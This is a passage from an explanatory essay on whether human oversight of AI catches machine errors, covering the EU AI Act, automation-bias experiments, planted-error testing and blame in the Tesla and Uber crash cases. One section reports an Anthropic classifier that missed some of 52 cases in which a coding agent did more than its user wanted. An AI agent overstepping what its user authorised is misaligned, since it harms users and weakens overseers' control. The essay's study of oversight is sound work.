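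METR, an outside group, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. This comes closer to measuring what AI contributes than a count of who led what, but it compares one company with its own past, when it also had fewer staff and less computing power. METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors, so other researchers can't check how METR weighed it.

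## Whether a person in the loop catches the machine's errors

Governments and companies often have a person check AI output for mistakes. This protects people only if the reviewer notices the mistakes and has the time and authority to stop them. At the software company that doubled its output, people approved about half of pull requests without comment, and nobody can tell from the records which of those they had read carefully. The main legal rules on human oversight also don't measure how carefully people review the output.

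### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, education, credit and policing. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that an overseer can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Providers must also enable the overseer to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong.

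These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments published in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Article 14 is most specific about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Suppose each checker confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of false matches get past both, but if the same lookalikes fool them both, 20% do, as many as with one checker.

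The article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* lists effective oversight among the requirements that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but not that anyone would press it in time. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether making people aware of automation bias is enough. The Act makes the provider responsible for raising that awareness, but over-reliance depends partly on the workplace, which the provider doesn't control.

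American military policy is looser and does not require a human in the loop. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is a flexible term that sets no fixed level of judgment. A commander can satisfy the policy by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then selects its own targets.

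The Defense Department requires realistic testing of the weapon and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum for how often operators must stop a wrongful attack. It also exempts some weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them. These include weapons that target equipment rather than people and defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, when a supervisor has the least time to intervene.

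International rules are at an earlier stage. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva adopted a report that describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. This makes it harder to test an overseer, because the test has to specify what the person is overseeing.

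The draft of that report required human judgement and control, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed its specific measures as practical guidance. But Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that these words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. In November, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They have yet to settle what human control requires or how to measure it.

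### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

The obvious way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to give them some. An evaluation could work like this:

1. Collect outputs whose correctness is already known, and plant errors of the kinds the machine really makes.
2. Record how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects.
3. Repeat the test with different error rates and time limits.
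4. Compare the outputs that pass review with those the machine would have released by itself.

Both counts in the second step are necessary because overall accuracy is almost useless when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves every output is 99% accurate but catches none of the errors.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct outputs rejected, of 9,900 | Decisions that were right |
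|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 | 990 | 89.2% |
| Reads carefully | 80 | 198 | 97.8% |

A reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate but catches no errors, while the careful reviewer scores lower on accuracy but cuts the number of errors released from 100 to 20. Ignoring the reviewer's time, careful review is worthwhile if releasing an error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. That is surely true of a wrong dose of medicine, but perhaps not of a clumsy sentence in an internal memo.

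Planting errors also makes the catch rate quicker to measure. Measuring a rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 errors. If the machine naturally gets 1% of its outputs wrong, someone would have to independently check about 6,000 outputs to find that many.

People look harder for things they often find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A test that plants errors in half of the outputs to save effort can therefore make a reviewer look much better than they will be at work, where errors are rarer.

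Airports already use a version of this method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. A hospital or bank could do the same, provided that the software removes each planted error before it affects anyone. The results would overstate how well people catch real errors if the planted ones were more obvious.

### When aids lead people into error

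Psychologists have been planting errors in automated aids since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. The instruments were always right, and half the students also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid did not flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed the instruction about 65% of the time.

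*Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that 25 airline pilots in a simulator made errors similar to those of students. The pilots missed about half of the automation failures planted in the flight. Those who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments were normal. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

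Doctors make the same kind of error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard risk categories after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
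|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but helped a lot when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The table has no results for unaided reading, so it doesn't show how many of those cases they would have got right alone.

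Training people to use AI may not be enough to make them catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Both groups could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases, but the researchers had put errors into one group's suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free suggestions scored 85%. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it didn't make the doctors reliable at catching errors.

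In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong advice from the AI led experts to abandon an initially good estimate in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With so few participants, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on frequency.

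Advice can still do more good than harm. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation Bias: Empirical Results Assessing Influencing Factors*, gave 26 British family doctors 20 prescribing cases and let them revise their answers after seeing a computer's advice. The doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 58%. The aid was worth having, but the doctors were poor protection against its mistakes, so a hospital that buys it to improve accuracy shouldn't assume that its doctors will also catch the aid's errors.

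### Overseers and a discriminatory AI

Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, so overseers may have to catch discrimination. To test whether they do, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

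The researchers first had 528 members of the public do arithmetic and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They then trained two kinds of AI on the results to predict who would do well as a worker or a borrower. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AI didn't receive either.

Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so a participant could see a man gaining points and a woman losing them. The researchers also warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

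Participants overrode the discriminatory AI no more often than the fair one, following each about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would have matched half of the recommendations, so they were not obeying blindly. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones.

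This is a serious result for Article 14, because the participants had the warning, the explanation and the power to override that the article asks for. But their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and nothing rewarded them for being fair. The generic AI also predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at about 91% against 85%, although the researchers didn't check this on a separate set of people. The participants were therefore choosing profitable applicants, and someone assigned to look for discrimination might have done better.

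The pay may be fairly realistic, though. In follow-up interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, continuously monitoring outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Monitoring is particularly useful here because a preference for men may be hard to establish without looking at many choices.

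### Better eyes or a lower threshold

A reviewer who catches few errors may be unable to recognise them or may be reluctant to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) separates these two causes by treating oversight as signal detection. D-prime measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, just as it measures a doctor's skill at detecting cancer. The *threshold* is how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer rejects it.

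The difference matters when an organisation tries to improve its reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has a d-prime of 1.5, catches 50% of errors and rejects 7% of correct outputs. A manager warns the reviewer about automation bias, and the catch rate rises to 80%. If the reviewer has only become more suspicious, d-prime is still 1.5 and the reviewer now rejects about 26% of correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, the reviewer would catch 30 more errors than before the warning but reject nearly 1,900 more correct outputs. A manager who counted only the catches would overestimate the warning's benefit.

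Langer and colleagues offer a framework, not an experiment, but it clarifies what others have measured. The professionals in the discrimination experiment rejected AI recommendations fairly readily, yet showed no ability to single out the discriminatory system. Making them more sceptical wouldn't have helped, because they needed a reason to look for discrimination and perhaps a way to recognise it.

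Usage data from coding agents can't separate users' skill at spotting harmful requests from their threshold for refusing. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its agent Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission to act. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful and users refused 700. The approval rate would be 93% whether those refusals included all of the harmful requests or none of them.

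Another Anthropic analysis, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), examined how people's supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

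That could be better oversight, since someone who isn't approving hundreds of requests can pay attention to the few actions that matter. It could also mean that the agent goes wrong more often when nobody approves its steps. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so the agent initiates some of what looks like human supervision. To find out whether these users catch more errors than new users do, researchers would need to plant errors in the agent's work.

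Anthropic tested an automated replacement for the permission requests, a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. To compare it with a person, we would need to know how many of the same 52 a typical user would have stopped after approving hundreds of harmless requests.

### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

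The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. He argued that the policies therefore give governments a reason to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. Officials can tell critics that a person makes the final decision, and they can blame that person if something goes wrong.

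Suppose a city wants software that predicts which parents will neglect their children. Critics say it is inaccurate and unfair to poor families. The city replies that a social worker will review every score, and the council approves the software. If the social worker rarely recognises a bad score, the review has done more to get the software approved than to correct its errors.

The experiments support the first step well, though people do catch some errors. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what governments would have done without the promise of oversight. Some would have dropped the software, and others would have used it without any review. Green's claim is plausible for controversial systems, where officials need an answer to their critics. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar warning in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*,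 that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

This criticism only partly applies to the AI Act, which presents oversight as a defence against risks that remain after its other requirements are met. A provider can't legally leave a system inaccurate on the grounds that someone will check it. But an overseer who catches nothing still gives false comfort about the remaining risks.

Green wants an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the people and keep the software. His proposal would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency. An agency could offer the results of a planted-error test as evidence, and failing the test would be a reason to redesign the system or not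 use it.

### Other reasons to keep a person

A person may be included in the loop for reasons other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles. A person may correct mistakes, keep the system going when it breaks down, slow it down, or help users deal with it. A person may also justify decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility, show that human values have a place in the process, or be there simply to preserve a job.

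An official who reviews a computer's refusals of disability benefits may agree with nearly all of them. If the computer is usually right, she may catch almost no errors. She can still listen to applicants, explain the refusals in terms they understand, and consider evidence that nobody entered into the system. Applicants may reasonably feel that the state owes them this, even when the decision stays the same.

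This is a good answer to anyone who would remove people from a system solely because they don't improve its accuracy, but a weaker one to Green, who objects to claims that oversight makes a system safe or fair. An official who treats applicants with respect may be valuable without being a safeguard, so a government that needs a safeguard would still have to find one. Crootof and her co-authors also reject the idea that adding a person fixes a bad system. They want lawmakers to state what the person is for and to give that person the conditions to succeed.

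Each purpose then needs its own test. If an appeal officer has never reversed a decision, either appeals are of little use or every decision was correct. An auditor could find out which by sending through some cases that the officer ought to reverse. To test justification, the auditor could check whether the official's reasons match what actually determined the decision. If an official makes up a plausible reason for a score she can't explain, the applicant still doesn't know why he lost his benefit.

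Purposes can also conflict. A hospital that wants a doctor to comfort patients and explain results should give each consultation plenty of time. If it also expects the same doctor to check 200 AI reports a day, the doctor will do one of the jobs less well.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

One popular remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in meals to lower the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. As a group, these others accepted wrong suggestions less often than those who saw them immediately, but they still accepted some. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

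Deciding before seeing an AI's advice can make people reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have become reluctant to give up an answer once they had committed to it.

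Having people answer before they see the machine's advice suits those who accept too much of it, but many people don't. In the clinical studies behind Campagner and colleagues' "dominance trap", doctors answered first and lost most of their potential gain by rejecting good advice. An organisation needs to measure how often its staff accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice before choosing this remedy. The organisation may also have a legal motive for choosing it, since jurors were more forgiving of the radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag.

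*Selective referral* instead sends people only the cases where they are most likely to help. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI and when to refer a scan to a doctor. Compared with the usual two readers, the system cut false alarms on British breast-screening records by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced the doctors' workload by 66%.

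The study used old records that already contained the doctors' opinions, so it couldn't test how doctors would behave if they saw only the referred scans. They might do better, because cancers would be more common among those scans. The Swedish screening trial is stronger evidence that sorting can work in practice, although at least one person still read every mammogram.

Referral leaves the machine's high-confidence errors unchecked. Suppose that in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, people miss errors at the same rates as they missed rare tools. Someone who reviews everything misses 30% of the errors and catches 70. If the machine refers the 1,000 outputs with the lowest confidence, and these contain 80 of the errors, about one in twelve referred outputs is wrong. At that error rate, the reviewer misses roughly 16% of the 80 and catches 67, while checking a tenth as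 many outputs. But if the referred outputs contain only 30 of the errors, the reviewer can catch at most 30.

An organisation using referral should therefore also have people check a random sample of the outputs the machine would have released without review. This won't catch many errors, but it will show whether the machine's confidence is a good guide to where they are.

A smaller review load should help even without sorting, though the evidence is less direct. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the electronic reminders that 112 primary-care clinicians received. For each extra reminder in a consultation, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept any given one. The study didn't assign the number of reminders at random, and patients who trigger many of them are probably sicker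 and leave the doctor with less time. It also measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they caught a machine's errors.

Having reviewers check only a random sample of outputs gives them more time for each one, but errors are no more common in the sample, so it doesn't reduce their tendency to miss rare errors. The outputs outside the sample also go unchecked. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors when reading everything would have to catch every error in a random half of the outputs to catch as many overall, on average.

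## Who is held responsible when a joint system fails

A reviewer who misses a machine's error may be held responsible for the harm, and so may the company that built the machine. One way to decide between them is by role responsibility, the duties that come with a person's job or position. A driver, for example, has a duty to watch the road even while the car steers itself. Another way is by causal responsibility, the difference each party made to the outcome. Courts consider both, but what a party has to pay also depends on how badly it behaved and who is suing.

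### A crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, while McGee was on the loop, meaning he had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The unlit road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran the stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

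Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom sent the case to a jury in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the source of many of the agreed facts. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster. Pressing it overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. The dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

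McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, he would have had about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would barely have touched the brake before impact.

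McGee had misused the system before. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park and back to Drive. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

He testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely, even with Autopilot on. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he wrongly expected it to stop for a parked car.

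### What each side argued

The plaintiffs said Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and failed to respond to obstacles it had detected. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still switch it on elsewhere. The plaintiffs argued that this design made drivers complacent, so his carelessness was foreseeable. They also pointed to Tesla's publicity, including a video describing the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

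In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash by speeding, looking away and keeping his foot on the accelerator. It said no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions. Emergency braking at the time responded to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and a system that responded to more than that might brake for hazards that weren't there. According to Tesla, the car detected the Tahoe in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

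This is a good answer to the complaint about braking, but not to the complaint that the car should have refused to run Autopilot on that road or after so many strikeouts. Neither refusal would have needed better sensors. Tesla replied that only one model in 2019, a Cadillac, limited its system to approved roads, and that the Cadillac was different because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. So the restriction was unusual, but a manufacturer could build it.

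The plaintiffs' case was weaker on causation. Their expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that she could only speculate about whether McGee would have used his phone if he had not had Autopilot. People also run that stop sign in ordinary cars. Bloom still let the claim proceed, because under Florida law an injury can have several *proximate causes*, which are causes important enough to make someone liable. The jury could therefore hold both the driver and the company responsible.

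### What a 33% share means

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The table combines figures from Tesla's motion, Insurance Journal and Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
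| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. The jury valued the whole loss at $129 million, but Tesla owes nearly twice that because its 33% share of the fault reduced only the compensatory damages, not the punitive damages.

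The jury's 67/33 split is a legal judgment of conduct, not a measure of causal influence. McGee's marginal contribution was the whole of the harm, because there would have been no crash if he had looked up. The missing warning also contributed the whole of it if the plaintiffs are right that a timely warning would have saved Benavides. The Shapley value would give each party half. Douer and Meyer's entropy-based measure would need data from many drives, and the jury had one crash. The jury weighed the conduct of a man who sped along a dark road without looking against that of a company that sold a system he could easily misuse, and another jury could have weighed them differently on the same facts.

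The legal effect of a share of fault also depends on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had been the victim and had sued, the rules in most states would have given him nothing because he was mostly at fault, even though Tesla's design and its 33% share would have been the same.

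### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others, and that manufacturers will respond by offering fewer. That could happen, but if courts always put all the blame on the driver, manufacturers will have less reason to prevent misuse of their products.

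The dispute over the punitive damages is partly about whether the cap on them should reflect Tesla's 33% share of responsibility. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom counted the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber says that only Tesla's share counts, which would lower the cap to $127.7 million. It gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss. Under Bloom's reading, that company would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

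The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, notes that the plaintiffs won on *strict liability*, under which a manufacturer must pay for a defective product even if it was not negligent. The foundation adds that the jury made no specific findings about how culpable Tesla was. The 33% therefore doesn't by itself establish that anyone at Tesla behaved badly. The punitive award is better evidence of what the jury thought, since Florida law reserves such awards for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Whether the evidence met that standard is one of the questions on appeal, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

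### The test car in Tempe

A year before the Florida crash, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second pause before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before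 impact, so the pause used up most of the remaining time. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever its software was driving.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about complacency. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

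In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The investigators and prosecutors had different jobs and did not necessarily disagree. The board tries to prevent future accidents, so it can list every factor that someone could change and need not decide who deserves punishment. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, which is easier when video shows an operator looking at her phone than when many employees each contributed a small part of a bad design. As a result, prosecutors in Arizona charged only the operator, while the company was the only defendant before the jury in Florida.

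### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what she calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and about four minutes later it hit the water. The stall warning had stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot correctly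 lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back.

Elish accepted that the pilots made mistakes, but she objected that many accounts overlooked the role of automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then presented them with a confusing emergency. Bainbridge had described the same problem in chemical plants. Elish also discussed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led operators to believe that an open valve had closed.

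The Florida case does not fit her idea well. Before the trial, Tesla said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the crash "was caused by a distracted driver", which is the sort of explanation she warns about. But McGee did not have limited control in her sense, because he had chosen his speed, had a clear road ahead for 11 seconds and could have stopped at any time by looking up and braking. The jury also did not put all the blame on him.

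The Tempe crash is a closer fit. Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, so it was not unfair to hold her responsible. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly, and no one else at the company faced charges. The crumple-zone metaphor can mislead because it suggests a fixed amount of blame that lands on either the operator or the company. Others deserved more blame than they got, but that may not mean Vasquez deserved less.

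### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry about the opposite problem, in which nobody deserves the blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the usual view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and a user who follows the instructions can pass the blame back to the maker. But a machine that keeps learning while in use can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes no one will be responsible for what they do.

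Neither crash is a good example of such a gap, because in each case someone knew about the system's limits and could have changed them. Tesla knew that its emergency braking did not cover a vehicle parked across the end of a road, and Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second pause.

Matthias's critics argue that even when a machine learns unpredictably, the company that released it can be held responsible for choosing to expose people to behaviour it can't foresee, much as the keeper of a dangerous animal is held responsible for a bite. The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2015) argued that whether responsibility gaps appear will depend on the practices people adopt, not on the technology alone. People can assign duties to engineers and companies before anything goes wrong.

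The reply is persuasive about who should pay, since strict liability already works this way for defective products, but less so about blame. If a company has tested a machine as carefully as anyone could and it still kills someone in a way no one foresaw, the victim's family can be compensated, but there may be no one they could fairly resent. This gap in responsibility is smaller than the one Matthias described, and arguably many accidents with ordinary machines leave it too.

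### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to state what would prevent such gaps, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it is capable of, and can also understand why others might hold them responsible for its effects.

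Tracking concerns people's reasons, which can differ from the commands they are giving at the time. McGee was commanding the car to go by pressing the accelerator, as Tesla argued, but he had every reason not to hit a parked Tahoe with people beside it. A human passenger who saw the Tahoe would have shouted. The car had detected it and did nothing, so it failed the tracking condition that night.

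Tesla could answer that we should judge the design over millions of trips. Drivers also have good reasons not to want a car that brakes hard for things beside the road, and such braking could kill someone behind them. This justifies caution about automatic braking, but it is a weaker excuse for not warning the driver, because a false warning does much less harm than a false stop. But drivers would learn to ignore the warnings if too many were false.

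The tracing condition has two parts, and McGee met only one clearly. He knew that others would hold him responsible. He did not know what the car could do, since he expected it to stop for a parked vehicle. It is harder to say whether he could have known. The manual described Autopilot's limits, but the plaintiffs argued that it was hard to reach on the car's touchscreen and that Tesla's publicity contradicted it. People at Tesla understood those limits much better, and the company had data on how drivers like McGee were behaving. The outcome therefore traces more securely to Tesla than to the driver, although the jury gave the driver twice as much of the fault. The two judgments are compatible because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether anyone was in a position to control the system, while the jury also had to consider how recklessly McGee drove.

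### How people judge a human and a machine

Jurors bring their own habits of judgment to such cases. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. The Florida crash resembles the second kind if the jury was right that Autopilot was defective.

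In experiments published in 2026, participants judged stories in which a human user and an AI together caused harm. They judged the AI to be more of a cause when the human set the goal and the AI chose how to reach it, and the human to be more of a cause when the human chose both. But when the researchers swapped the roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even where both had performed the same action. This agrees with the finding above that observers hold a person more responsible for a joint failure when the teammate is an AI.

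People may find it odd to blame something that can't feel guilt or have known better. If so, the remaining blame would naturally fall on the designers. In the same 2026 experiments, participants judged the developer highly causal when the story included one, and this lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. A lawyer who wants to shift blame away from a driver would therefore do better to talk about the engineers than about the car. The plaintiffs in Florida did something like this by presenting Elon Musk's statements to the jury, which Tesla says was unfair.

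Like the mock-juror studies described earlier, these experiments used short written stories, so they show a tendency more reliably than they predict a verdict.

### What case records leave out

Court cases provide evidence that researchers rarely get, because witnesses testify under oath and judges can order companies to hand over internal data. Without the lawsuit, the public would probably not know about McGee's 23 strikeouts. A laboratory experiment could not show as much about how one driver came to rely on a machine over three months.

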